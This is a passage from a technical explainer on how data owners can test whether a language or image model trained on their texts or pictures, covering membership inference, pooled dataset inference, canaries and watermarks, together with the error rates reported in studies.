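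A claimant can reduce the difference in age by comparing texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. One of the eight collections does this with research papers from February and March 2023. The best membership test caught only 2.5 per cent of members at an FPR of 1 per cent, little better than guessing. The vocabulary still changed somewhat in that one month. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a tag linked to a conference deadline. Das and colleagues caught 2.7 per cent of members without a model, by looking for words more typical of February.

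This method also works only for texts published shortly before the cutoff, which rules out a novel from 2015. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer may have copied a particular website a year or more before the official cutoff, so that none of the site's latest articles were in the training data, even if all the older ones were. The older articles are also more likely to have spread across the web and left a stronger trace. The cutoff itself is unreliable too. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material, so a supposed non-member may be a member.

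Unpublished drafts avoid many of these difficulties. The novelist's drafts have the same author, subject and period as the printed book, and she can be confident that no developer had them. If the model's loss is much lower on the published chapter than on the drafts, this looks like good evidence that the model was trained on the chapter. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and may be easier to predict for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that publishing a book changes what other people write.

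They illustrate this with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could just as easily have been *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. In Britain, Leo and Osborne are about as common as Harry and Potter. This case is ideal for the method because the two versions differ only in a randomly chosen name. Now suppose a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model still trains on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter, but on nothing about Leo Osborne.

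A model that was not trained on the book might still give "Potter" a probability of 0.9 after "Harry", for a loss of about 0.1, but give "Osborne" a probability of 0.001 after "Leo", for a loss of 6.9. The published version would then have a much lower loss than the version with the changed name, and the test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the book. To find the true false positive rate, someone would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne everywhere on the web, undo the book's influence on popular culture, and train the model again.

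The same objection applies to some evidence in real disputes. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books. A model could produce such summaries after training only on other people's descriptions of the books. The problem should be smaller for an obscure novel, because few people have discussed it, but training on such a novel is also harder to detect.

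### When the model trained on something similar

A test can also raise a false alarm because the model trained on something very similar to the disputed item. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found this with image models. Their tests had a low false positive rate on the whole dataset, but the rate was up to several thousand times higher for images outside the training data that resembled one in it. If a network represents two images in nearly the same way, it gives nearly the same output for both, so it is hard to tell them apart with a test that relies on the output.

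Rezaei and Liu describe how a company could use this in court. The claimant presents pictures that the test identified as training data and cites the test's low overall false positive rate. The company responds with similar pictures that everyone agrees it did not use, perhaps because they date from after training ended. If the test flags many of those as well, the judge has reason to dismiss the case. The company doesn't need to know which test the claimant used.

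Other forensic fields have faced the same problem. DNA analysts adjust the probability of a chance match for the population group concerned, because some genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. Studies of firearm matching used to have examiners choose from a set that always included the right gun. Rezaei and Liu report that the false positive rate rose from 0.02 to 1.5 per cent in a similar study where the right gun might not be in the set.

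Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured the effect in language models. They found 200 groups of near-duplicate news articles, which exist because many sites publish the same report with small changes. They repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights, choosing at random which articles to include each time. They set the cut-offs for LiRA, the likelihood-ratio test, so that it flagged 1 per cent of articles when neither the article nor a near-copy was in the training data. When a near-copy was there but the article itself was not, the test flagged 99.7 per cent of articles.

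The null hypothesis that the model did not train on this article covers both situations, and the usual calibration considers only one of them. If a share $\pi$ of absent articles have a near-copy in the training data, the overall rate is

$$\text{FPR} = (1-\pi)\cdot P_{\text{neither}} + \pi \cdot P_{\text{copy only}}$$

With the figures above, a share of just 10 per cent would raise the FPR from 1 to about 11 per cent.

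A stricter cut-off lowers the false-alarm rate, but the test then misses most of what it should find. The table shows this for a simpler test, which applies one cut-off to the loss on all articles.

| In the training data | Flagged with the usual cut-off | Flagged with the stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the article nor a near-copy | 5% | At most 5% |
| A near-copy only | 88% | 5% |
| The article only | 34% | 0% |
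| Both | 99% | 17% |

False alarms can persist even when developers remove near-duplicates before training, as they often do. Liu, Liu and colleagues removed texts with an overlap of 80 per cent or more, measured in five-token sequences, and trained again. The looser copies that remained still caused false alarms in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, using a test designed to have a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Paraphrases with almost no shared wording caused them in 10 per cent of cases. All these figures come from fine-tuned models, where any trace of the data is probably stronger.

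Some researchers recommend that an auditor who can't rule out near-copies report only that the model trained on the article or something very like it. How much a claimant loses by this depends on the dispute. A novelist has little reason to care whether the developer used the original file or a pirated edition. But if a newspaper's report also appeared on a site that had licensed its text to the developer, the newspaper may lose its case if it can't show which version the developer used.

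### Controlling the share of wrong accusations

Some researchers instead try to guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of a test's accusations that are wrong. A publisher with 100 suspect books might accept a list in which one accusation in ten is expected to be wrong, even though it can't calculate the false positive rate for any particular book.

The method compares each suspect text with $n$ known non-members and calculates a p-value:

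$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of known non-members that look at least as much like members}}{n+1}$$

If 19 of 999 known non-members match or beat a book's score, that book has a p-value of 0.02. The publisher sorts its 100 p-values and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a limit of 10 per cent, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.10 \times k/100$, and accuses the $k$ books with the smallest p-values. If 20 books have p-values of 0.02 or less, the publisher can name all 20. Even if the developer had used none of the 100 books, about two would have p-values that low by chance, and two wrong accusations out of 20 is the 10 per cent that the publisher allowed.

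*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to keep the share of wrong accusations below a chosen limit, and reports tests on image classifiers. In one test with a limit of 15 per cent, 14.5 per cent of accusations were wrong. But the guarantee holds only if the known non-members are interchangeable with the non-members among the suspects. The method also requires extra data from the same distribution as the training data, which someone testing a closed chatbot would struggle to find.

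Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models. They accept the argument by Zhang and colleagues about single documents and offer a guarantee for a list instead. They also estimate what share of the suspect texts are members and lower the p-values accordingly, which lets the procedure flag more texts. But they suggest using private documents or texts from after the cutoff as known non-members, which brings back the problem of finding a fair comparison.

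The guarantee held in the paper's tests. On WikiMIA, with a limit of 5 per cent, 4.94 per cent of accusations were wrong. But every non-member in WikiMIA dates from 2023 or later, so the non-members used for calibration match those among the suspects. The publisher's suspect books would all be older than the cutoff, so newer books would be a poor guide to the scores of any suspect books the developer never used. The method also found few members under strict limits. With one model and a limit of 10 per cent, it found between 1.7 and 5.9 per cent of them, depending on which score it used.

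Well-matched non-members make the guarantee more credible but don't make the test more sensitive. Banaei and colleagues had well-matched non-members and a nearly ideal reference model, and applied the same procedure with a limit of 5 per cent. The plain reference ratio flagged no members, even when half of the documents in the pool were members. The standardised version flagged 54 of 4,832 on average, along with three non-members. A claimant who insists on this level of reliability may therefore be unable to accuse anyone.

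### Realistic cut-offs and public recipes

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) examines how far LiRA's positive results can be trusted in practice. Most earlier evaluations set the cut-off using the target model's own labelled training data, which an outsider doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez set it using shadow models instead, and they trained their models with standard techniques against overfitting, as a careful developer would.

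Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent on a collection of small photographs, but the actual rate averaged 0.033 per cent and varied enormously between models. When 10 per cent of the tested pictures had been in the training data, 91 per cent of the flagged pictures were flagged correctly. When only 1 per cent had been, this fell to 67 per cent. For models that started from a pre-trained network, 71 per cent were correct when 10 per cent of the tested pictures had been in the training data. Jebreel and Sánchez argue that a confident claim about one individual would require nearly all flags to be correct. Repeating the whole procedure also produced quite different lists of flagged pictures.

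These experiments used images and shopping records, so the percentages may not apply to text. They also depend on 256 shadow models, which the novelist can't train. She can still ask an expert witness where the cut-off came from, what base rate the expert assumed and whether a second run would flag the same chapters.

A false alarm is easier to rule out when a developer publishes its data and training recipe, because an outsider can then train a model close to the counterfactual one. In the twin study, a model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good a reference as the twin, because random differences between training runs were small. A reference model reconstructed from a published description might do worse. Even with the twin as the reference, fewer than one in 100 accusations would be right at a base rate of 0.2 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

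Only the developer of a closed model can train such a reference. A claimant without the developer's cooperation can still follow Rezaei and Liu's suggestion to use a membership test as a lead and then look for other evidence. For instance, a long passage that the model reproduces word for word is much harder to explain as a coincidence than a low loss.

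## Does testing a whole collection work better?

Testing a whole collection works much better, provided the owner also has a comparable set of texts that the model certainly did not train on. One document's quirks can hide the faint trace of a single training pass. When a tester averages over many documents, the quirks largely cancel out and the trace remains. Researchers call this pooled test "dataset inference." *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, describes a single document's membership in the training data as close to undetectable and the pooled problem as much easier. The weakness of the pooled test is that averaging also preserves any other consistent difference between the two sets of texts.

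### How the test works

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version for language models. Suppose a publisher suspects that a developer trained on its novels. The publisher assembles a suspect set of passages from the published books and a held-out set of similar passages it has never shared. A tester then divides each set into two halves, A and B.

The tester computes 52 membership scores, many of them overlapping, for every passage in the A halves. They include the loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K%, comparisons with reference models, and comparisons between the loss on a passage and the loss on a copy containing typos or synonyms. The tester then fits a linear regression that weights the scores to best separate suspect passages (labelled 0) from held-out ones (labelled 1). The weights have to be fitted again each time because no single score works on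 every kind of text. Scores based on altered copies helped on one collection of web pages but not on another.

With 52 scores to choose from, a regression can separate almost any two piles of text by luck. The tester therefore applies the weights to the B halves, which played no part in choosing them. Each passage gets a single number $m$, and a t-test checks whether the held-out average is higher than the suspect average by more than chance would explain:

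$$t = \frac{\bar{m}_{\text{held-out}} - \bar{m}_{\text{suspect}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{held-out}}^2/n + s_{\text{suspect}}^2/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages in each B half and $s$ is the spread of their scores. Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the p-values by a strict rule. If all ten p-values were 0.01, the combined value would be about 0.096, just under their cut-off of 0.1.

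Maini and colleagues tried the method on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile has 22 parts, such as research papers and forum posts, and its compilers set aside a random sample of each part before training. The test detected training on all 20 of the parts the researchers tried, often with p-values around $10^{-30}$. About 100 passages were enough for more than half of the 20, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. The test raised no false alarms when the researchers compared two groups of set-aside texts, but 20 clean results are still compatible with a false positive rate as high as 14 per cent.

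The method has three requirements. The tester needs grey-box access, because nearly all the scores depend on the model's word probabilities, which the newest commercial models no longer return. The held-out set must be strictly private, since a leaked copy might end up in the training data. Both sets must be drawn from the same source in the same way, so that any passage was equally likely to end up in either.

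Maini and colleagues would have a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, run the test, since it can get probabilities from the developer and keep the owner's private texts secret. The arbiter also has to check how the owner chose the held-out set, because an owner who picked unusually difficult passages could make an innocent developer look guilty.

### How many documents it takes

The twin study by Banaei and colleagues shows how quickly evidence builds up as pairs of documents are added. A coin flip decided which document of each matched pair went into the training data. Training on a document once raised its average log-probability per token by 0.0221 more than its partner's, but this difference varied across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309. The effect size $d$, the ratio of these two figures, is about 0.71, so for a single pair the effect is smaller than the noise.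 Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the noise to a standard error of $0.0309/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.0086, which makes the effect about 2.6 times the noise.

The number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ depends on the false positive rate the tester will accept and $z_\beta$ on the share of used collections the test should catch. For an FPR of 5 per cent and a TPR of 80 per cent (statisticians would say 80 per cent power), the two values are 1.645 and 0.842. The top of the fraction is then 6.18, and with $d$ at 0.71 the answer is 13 pairs.

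A court would want a false positive rate below 5 per cent, and pooling makes that fairly easy to achieve. The last column below applies the same formula to a rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Reference model | Effect size $d$ | Pairs needed at 5% FPR | Pairs needed at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.71 | 13 | about 31 |
| A run with the same data in another order | 0.68 | 14 | about 34 |
| The model published before the stage | 0.27 | 87 | about 215 |

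So cutting false alarms fiftyfold takes only about two and a half times as many documents. On single documents, the same test at the same strictness caught 0.19 per cent of members. With the twin as reference, the AUC also rose, from 0.767 for one document to 0.949 for ten and 0.990 for 20. With only the published model as reference, the AUC for ten documents was 0.771, about the same as for one document with the twin.

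Because $d$ is squared, a small change in it has a large effect on the number of pairs needed. For research papers alone, $d$ was 0.61 after one exposure and 0.88 after two, which reduces the number from about 17 pairs to eight. The test needs more pairs if the developer used only part of the collection. If it used a quarter of the publisher's books, the average effect falls to about a quarter, and the test needs roughly 16 times as many pairs, or about 200 instead of 13.

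The formula also applies to differences that don't come from training on the suspect texts. If those texts are slightly easier for the model to predict than the held-out ones, with an effect size of 0.1, a test with about 620 pairs will give a false alarm 80 per cent of the time, and adding more pairs will make a false alarm nearly certain. This is why the twin study almost always gave a false alarm when it compared unused papers with question-and-answer posts. The training run had improved the model's predictions more for papers in general than for posts, and that gap was larger than the effect of training on a particular document.

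### Making up a held-out set

Even texts by one writer on one subject can fail the matching requirement. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on posts left out of training, with other left-out posts as the held-out set. The test gave a false positive every time, with p-values of 0.002 or lower.

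Zhao and colleagues blame differences in topic. Each post has its own vocabulary, so the two piles differed by chance, depending on which posts fell into each. The t-test probably made this worse by treating snippets as independent, even though the researchers took between five and 25 from each post. Twenty-five snippets from one post, all about the same subject, are much weaker evidence than 25 snippets from 25 posts.

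They solve this by generating the held-out set. They cut the owner's texts into snippets of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a separate language model on some of them. They then give that model the opening of each remaining snippet, and it generates an ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings become the held-out set. An off-the-shelf chatbot isn't suitable for this. When GPT-4 paraphrased the texts, a simple classifier could tell real from synthetic text with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words like "remarkable" and "moreover".

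Even good imitations differ a little from real text, so the method adds a correction. One classifier predicts from the words alone whether an ending is real or invented. Another also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the suspect model never trained on the texts, its scores should not help, so the test checks whether the second classifier does better than the first. On the blog posts used for training, adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 (p = 0.01). On the unused posts, the AUC barely changed (p = 0.13).

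With a cut-off of 0.05, the method also gave the right answer for used and unused texts from all 16 parts of the Pile that Zhao and colleagues tried. But four of the 16 unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the original method's looser cut-off of 0.1 would have wrongly identified them as used.

### Working from text alone

Two groups have tried to test collections without word probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection, has it complete passages from the rest, and measures how much the completions differ from those it gave before fine-tuning. The researchers expect a larger difference if the model has trained on the collection before, because fine-tuning revives patterns already in the weights. The tester repeats the process with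 text the model is known not to have trained on and compares the two differences.

With a cut-off of 0.1, this method identified 15 of 22 collections used to train a small Pythia model and flagged none of 22 unused ones. Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, for about $156 per collection. The p-value was 0.00006 for books believed to be in its training data and 0.71 for books believed not to be. But one result of each kind isn't enough to establish an error rate. The method still needs a matched held-out set, and it works only if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

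*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only ordinary replies from the suspect model. The researchers take five open models that never trained on the collection and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep the questions on which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers clearly towards the answer in the collection. Then they check whether the suspect model answers these questions more like the fine-tuned copies or more like the originals, and use the majority result to decide whether it trained on the collection.

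In one of their examples of such a trace, GPT-3.5 at first gave a textbook definition when asked what a verb is. After fine-tuning on a collection whose answer listed swimming, hiking, biking, roller skating and skydiving, it listed the same five activities in the same order. But models not trained on the collection also match many answers by coincidence, so the method relies on counting matches across many questions.

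The test classified all 160 suspect models correctly across four collections when the innocent models had trained on unrelated data. In a harder trial, the innocent models had trained on the other half of the same collection, which resembles the situation of a developer that licensed similar material from someone else. The test then wrongly flagged two of 20 publicly released models on one collection and three of 20 on another, with no errors on the remaining two. The method also fails if the developer used less than half of the collection. The researchers tested it only on sets of questions and answers, so a novel would first have to be converted into that form.

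### A test of reliability

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods on large, tidy collections. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods on 25 models under less favourable conditions. They looked for benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to measure their models. A benchmark usually has a training part, which developers may train on, and a test part, which they should not. Benchmarks are far smaller than the collections developers use for the main stage of training, so they are closer in size to what a claimant might have.

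Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60 per cent) were correct. The third method in the table, CoDeC, places another item from the same collection before a text and checks whether this makes the model less confident about the text. If the model's confidence often drops, it has probably trained on the collection.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with a real held-out set | 105 of 144 (73%) | False alarms when the two sets differ; missed training on small, specialised sets |
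| Dataset inference with synthetic held-out text | 25 of 47 (53%) | Too little text to produce good imitations |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Similar scores for used and unused parts of a collection |

The totals mix easy and hard cases, so a claimant couldn't quote them as error rates. On parts of the Pile with properly matched held-out texts, the original method got 28 of 32 verdicts right, and all four errors were missed detections. On OLMo 2, it correctly detected the training part of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in all three sizes of the model. But in all three sizes it also reported training on MMLU and DROP, two benchmarks whose training parts the developer had not used, so six of its nine positive verdicts on OLMo 2 were false.

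The held-out sets in those six cases were the benchmarks' own test parts. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that these differ from the rest of each benchmark in difficulty, style or construction. A publisher that compared its published books with its rejected manuscripts would risk a similar mismatch.

The synthetic method had a different problem, which was that its imitations could be poor. With 2,000 texts from each part of the Pile, a classifier could often spot the imitations from the words alone, with an AUC of almost 0.9, and the method got 12 of 32 verdicts right. When the generator was trained on nearly the whole of each part, the method got 23 right, so it helps most when the owner has a lot of text. Zarzecki and colleagues ran all three methods with default settings, and careful tuning might improve the results, but they conclude that a developer's own records of its training data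 are still more reliable evidence.

### Collections of pictures

The same approach works on image generators, and sometimes needs far fewer items. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) built a version called *CDI* for diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. They report that an owner with as few as 70 pictures can detect their use with more than 99 per cent confidence. This means that if the test's assumptions hold, it would wrongly flag an unused collection less than 1 per cent of the time, but the share of accusations that are right could still be lower than 99 per cent.

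In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) put the requirement for diffusion models higher, at 200 or more pictures. As few as four were enough for autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Even a test of single pictures identified 94.6 per cent of members at an FPR of 1 per cent on one of these models, compared with 6.4 per cent for diffusion models. All the autoregressive models were trained on ImageNet, a public research collection that is small by commercial standards, so a photographer's work would probably leave a weaker trace in a generator trained on billions of pictures from the web.

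A photographer may also need to know how much of a portfolio the developer used, since American courts consider the amount taken when they decide whether a use was fair. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate this share. They treat the scores of the suspect pictures as a mixture:

$$p_{\text{suspect}}(s) = \pi\, p_{\text{member}}(s) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{non-member}}(s)$$

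Here $\pi$ is the share of the pictures that the developer used. To find out how non-members score, the researchers use a different type of generator to make a variation of each suspect picture. They also pass the originals through part of that generator so that both sets carry the same digital artefacts.

With 1,000 pictures and one of the ImageNet models, the estimate was off by 5.8 percentage points on average. If the developer had used 500 of the pictures, a typical estimate would be around 440 or 560. But the researchers left out the case in which the developer had used none, so the photographer would first need a separate test to show that it used any.

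### Who has a suitable collection

A large publisher, news archive or picture agency has enough material, and a question-and-answer site has even more, but they all have difficulty finding a suitable held-out set. Material usually stayed private because an editor rejected it, a moderator removed it, or the author went on to improve it. Zhang and colleagues' objection to unpublished drafts also applies here, because publishing something changes what other people write. An owner is in the strongest position if its unpublished items stayed private by chance, as when an agency uploaded a random half of its photographs from each shoot.

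A writers' union could pool the work of members who have only a book or two each. Every member would have to contribute comparable unpublished writing as well as published work, or the test might detect differences between authors. A positive result would show that the developer used some of the pooled work, but it wouldn't identify whose. A member seeking payment for a particular book would still need other evidence.

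The novelist on her own has less to test with than the length of her book suggests, because even a thousand passages from it share the same characters, plot and style, much like the snippets from the blogger's posts. A job applicant has only one profile and a patient only one medical record, so neither can run a pooled test alone. The hospital has thousands of records and could run one, but it may itself have given them to the developer.

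## Can you mark your data so that its use shows later?

An owner can mark material that is still unpublished, but a model usually has to train on many copies of the mark before a test can detect it. Tests on ordinary documents are difficult because the owner can't find texts that are truly comparable to the disputed ones. An owner who plants a mark avoids this problem by picking it at random from a long list before publication. The unused marks later serve as the comparison, because they show how a model treats a mark it never trained on.

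Researchers call a single planted string or invented passage a canary. A data watermark is a statistical or factual mark spread through the whole collection. The same statistical argument applies to both.

### Why the choice has to be random

Suppose a newspaper draws a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the code of its web pages, where readers won't see it but programs that gather training data will collect it. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with the number 456-844-200. When a new model comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on this number and on other numbers it could have drawn, then ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the model never trained on the marked pages, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top.

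Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of candidate numbers, $x$ for the one the newspaper drew, and $\text{rank}(f,x)$ for its place in the sorted list under model $f$. The newspaper accuses the developer if the rank is $k$ or better. The false positive rate is then at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any model that did not depend on $x$, at most $k$ candidates can hold the top $k$ places, and $x$ was equally likely to be any candidate, so its chance of being one of them is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$.
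2. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all the models that training might have produced.

$$\text{FPR} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\Pr_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\big(\text{rank}(f,x) \le k\big)\right] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Suppose the newspaper compares its number with 999 others and decides beforehand to make an accusation only if its own is among the 10 the model rates most likely. Its false positive rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. With 100,000 candidates and the same top 10, the limit falls to 0.01 per cent. The newspaper doesn't need to train a second model or know anything about the developer's data. A badly trained model might give a low loss to a number it never trained on, but that would lead to a false accusation only if the newspaper happened to have drawn that number.

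The proof works only if the draw is truly random, so an editor can't choose a number that looks nice. The mark also must not influence anything else in the training data. The name "Harry Potter" would fail this condition because reviewers and fans repeat it. A meaningless string in a page's code is safer, since hardly anyone will read it. If another site copies the whole page, including the string, a positive result would still correctly show that the model trained on a copy of the marked page, but not where the developer got it.

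The newspaper also has to convince other people that it made the draw before publication. In *SIGIL*, Weinberg (2026) suggests depositing a sealed list of the marks with a third party. If the newspaper checks ten models at a 1 per cent false positive rate each, it has up to a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accusing at least one developer, so it should use a stricter cut-off for each model.

### How many copies it takes

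The guarantee covers only false alarms. A test can still miss a mark that the model trained on, and it usually will if the training data contained only one copy of the mark.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, trained small models from scratch on text in which some documents ended with the same random string. They measured how many standard deviations the loss on that string fell below the average loss on other random strings. Adding the string to more documents increased this distance, but only slightly beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings also increased it, because the loss is averaged over the whole string and so varies less from one long random string to another.

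To check this on a large model, Wei and colleagues used marks that were already in its training data. Programmers often post hashes, which are random-looking strings of characters computed from files. The researchers counted how often particular hashes appeared in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, and compared the model's loss on them with its loss on random strings of the same length. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Some 128-character hashes gave very strong results after 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100.

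Two of the long hashes occurred many times but left only a weak trace, because the repeats were mostly in one document. An owner should therefore spread a mark across many documents.

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) report less encouraging results from a planned experiment. They worked with a team training a model with 1.3 billion weights from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted a trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books, repeating it at random places. Most of the traps were passages generated by another language model, ranging from ordinary prose to near gibberish. The finished model had made two passes over these books. The table gives the AUC for the generated traps under the best-performing test, which uses a reference model.

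| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest trap, repeated 1,000 times, was reasonably detectable. Those copies total 100,000 tokens, which would roughly double the length of the average book in the collection (about 98,000 tokens). Without traps, existing tests had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524 on books from the same collection. Among the longest, most repeated traps, the less predictable ones were easier to detect, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least.

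BLOOM's size may help explain why 90 copies were enough in one study and 1,000 barely enough in the other. It has about 135 times as many weights as the smaller model, and Wei and colleagues found in their own experiments that larger models retain marks better. Another possible reason is that each trap was confined to one book. Dilution doesn't explain the difference, because the most repeated traps each appeared about once per 1.5 billion tokens over the smaller model's two training passes, compared with about once per 3.8 billion for a hash with 90 occurrences in BLOOM's data. Large commercial models may be closer to BLOOM in size, although they train on much more text.

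A novelist can't print a trap 1,000 times in a book, but an online publisher could hide it in thousands of articles. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler picks up a trap from an invisible part of a page.

### Lookalike letters and invented facts

Owners can also alter the text itself. Many letters look almost identical to letters in other alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Wei and colleagues listed 28 such substitutions and, for each word in the collection, chose at random which letters to replace. The page looks the same to a reader, but a model receives different tokens. In one example, "have" changes from one token to four.

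In small models, this mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. It weakened when several owners used the same method. Most words have only a few lookalike spellings, so once enough owners mark their collections, the model trains on nearly all of those spellings and one owner's choices no longer stand out. Random strings don't have this problem because there are so many possible ones.

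All these tests need word probabilities, which the newest commercial models don't return. Some marks can be detected without them because they show up in the model's output. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes marks made of characters that don't display on screen. Each mark consists of a cue and a reply. The owner puts the cue in a prompt and checks whether the model's output contains the matching reply.

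In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) plant invented facts instead. They made up a dish called Heritage Pie and picked its country, meat, vegetable and fruit at random from lists of possible answers, which made it an Argentine dessert of pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model then wrote many different passages about it. The owner can test a suspect model by asking what is in a Heritage Pie.

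If each list has 50 entries, there are 6.25 million possible pies, and the rank test works as it does for nine-digit numbers. A model that never trained on the passages may well favour some answers, such as France over Argentina. This doesn't bias the test, because the draw was equally likely to pick any country on the list.

Cui and colleagues first trained models with 160 million weights from scratch on 100 million tokens, and could detect the pie from the loss once the data included 256 passages about it. They then took a model with 7 billion weights, already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it further on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 passages about the pie. After they also fine-tuned it on quiz questions, it gave the planted detail in 76.5 per cent of its answers, a strong result for a test that uses only text. But the passages made up roughly half a per cent of the added data,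 a much larger share than one publisher's text would have in the main training data of a commercial model.

Anyone who tries this on a chatbot should turn off web search. Otherwise the chatbot may find the page with the invented fact and answer correctly, even if its model was never trained on that page.

### Text that favours certain words

Another kind of mark is a slight preference for certain words. The owner has a language model rewrite the text before publication. At each step, a secret key and the last few words determine a random split of the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", and the rewriting model gives the green words a somewhat higher probability. The lists keep changing, so a reader sees no pattern, but anyone with the key can reconstruct them and count the green words. (Developers can use the same technique to show that a text came from their model.)

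If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of $T$ tokens should contain about $\gamma T$ green ones. The test measures how far the actual count $G$ exceeds this, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Zhang and colleagues give an example with 28 green tokens where about 9 were expected. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the passage has 36 tokens and $z$ is $19/2.6$, or 7.3. They put the probability of that count in unmarked text at $7 \times 10^{-14}$, which is close to what a bell curve gives. An exact calculation for 36 tokens gives about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, or one in 20 billion, which is still negligible.

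The excess is so large because the model in their example reproduces the marked story word for word. More often, a model trained on marked text only picks up a mild preference for green tokens. Training raises the probability of whichever tokens came next in the text, and in marked text those are green more often than chance would explain. The owner therefore needs a lot of output to detect the preference. Suppose 27 per cent of a model's tokens are green, instead of the 25 per cent expected by chance. Over 36 tokens, the difference is less than one token. Over 10,000 tokens, there are 2,700 green tokens instead of 2,500, and $z$ is 4.6.

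*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes how to look for this preference when the tester can see the model's predictions. The tester feeds the marked text to the suspect model, records the word it rates most likely at each point, and counts how many of those words are green. With a closed model, the tester has to count green words in its replies. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) warns against counting word sequences that also appear in the prompt, because a model can copy green words from a marked prompt without having trained on them.

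According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers can detect an inherited preference with confidence when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the mark. That may be a few hundred documents in a company's fine-tuning data, but in BLOOM's training data it would have been 17 billion tokens, far more than a newspaper publishes.

### The newest results

The strongest measurements come from fine-tuning. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called TRACE that needs only a model's replies. It marks text with SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind technique related to the green list. The key assigns each possible next word a random series of zeros and ones, and candidate words go through rounds in which a one beats a zero. Averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps its original probability.

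The researchers rewrote four collections of questions and answers in this way and fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion weights on each collection. They then asked the fine-tuned models the original questions and collected 100,000 tokens of replies. They scored only the 40,000 tokens where another model was least sure what would come next, since a mark has most effect where several words would fit. Unmarked replies should average a score of one half.

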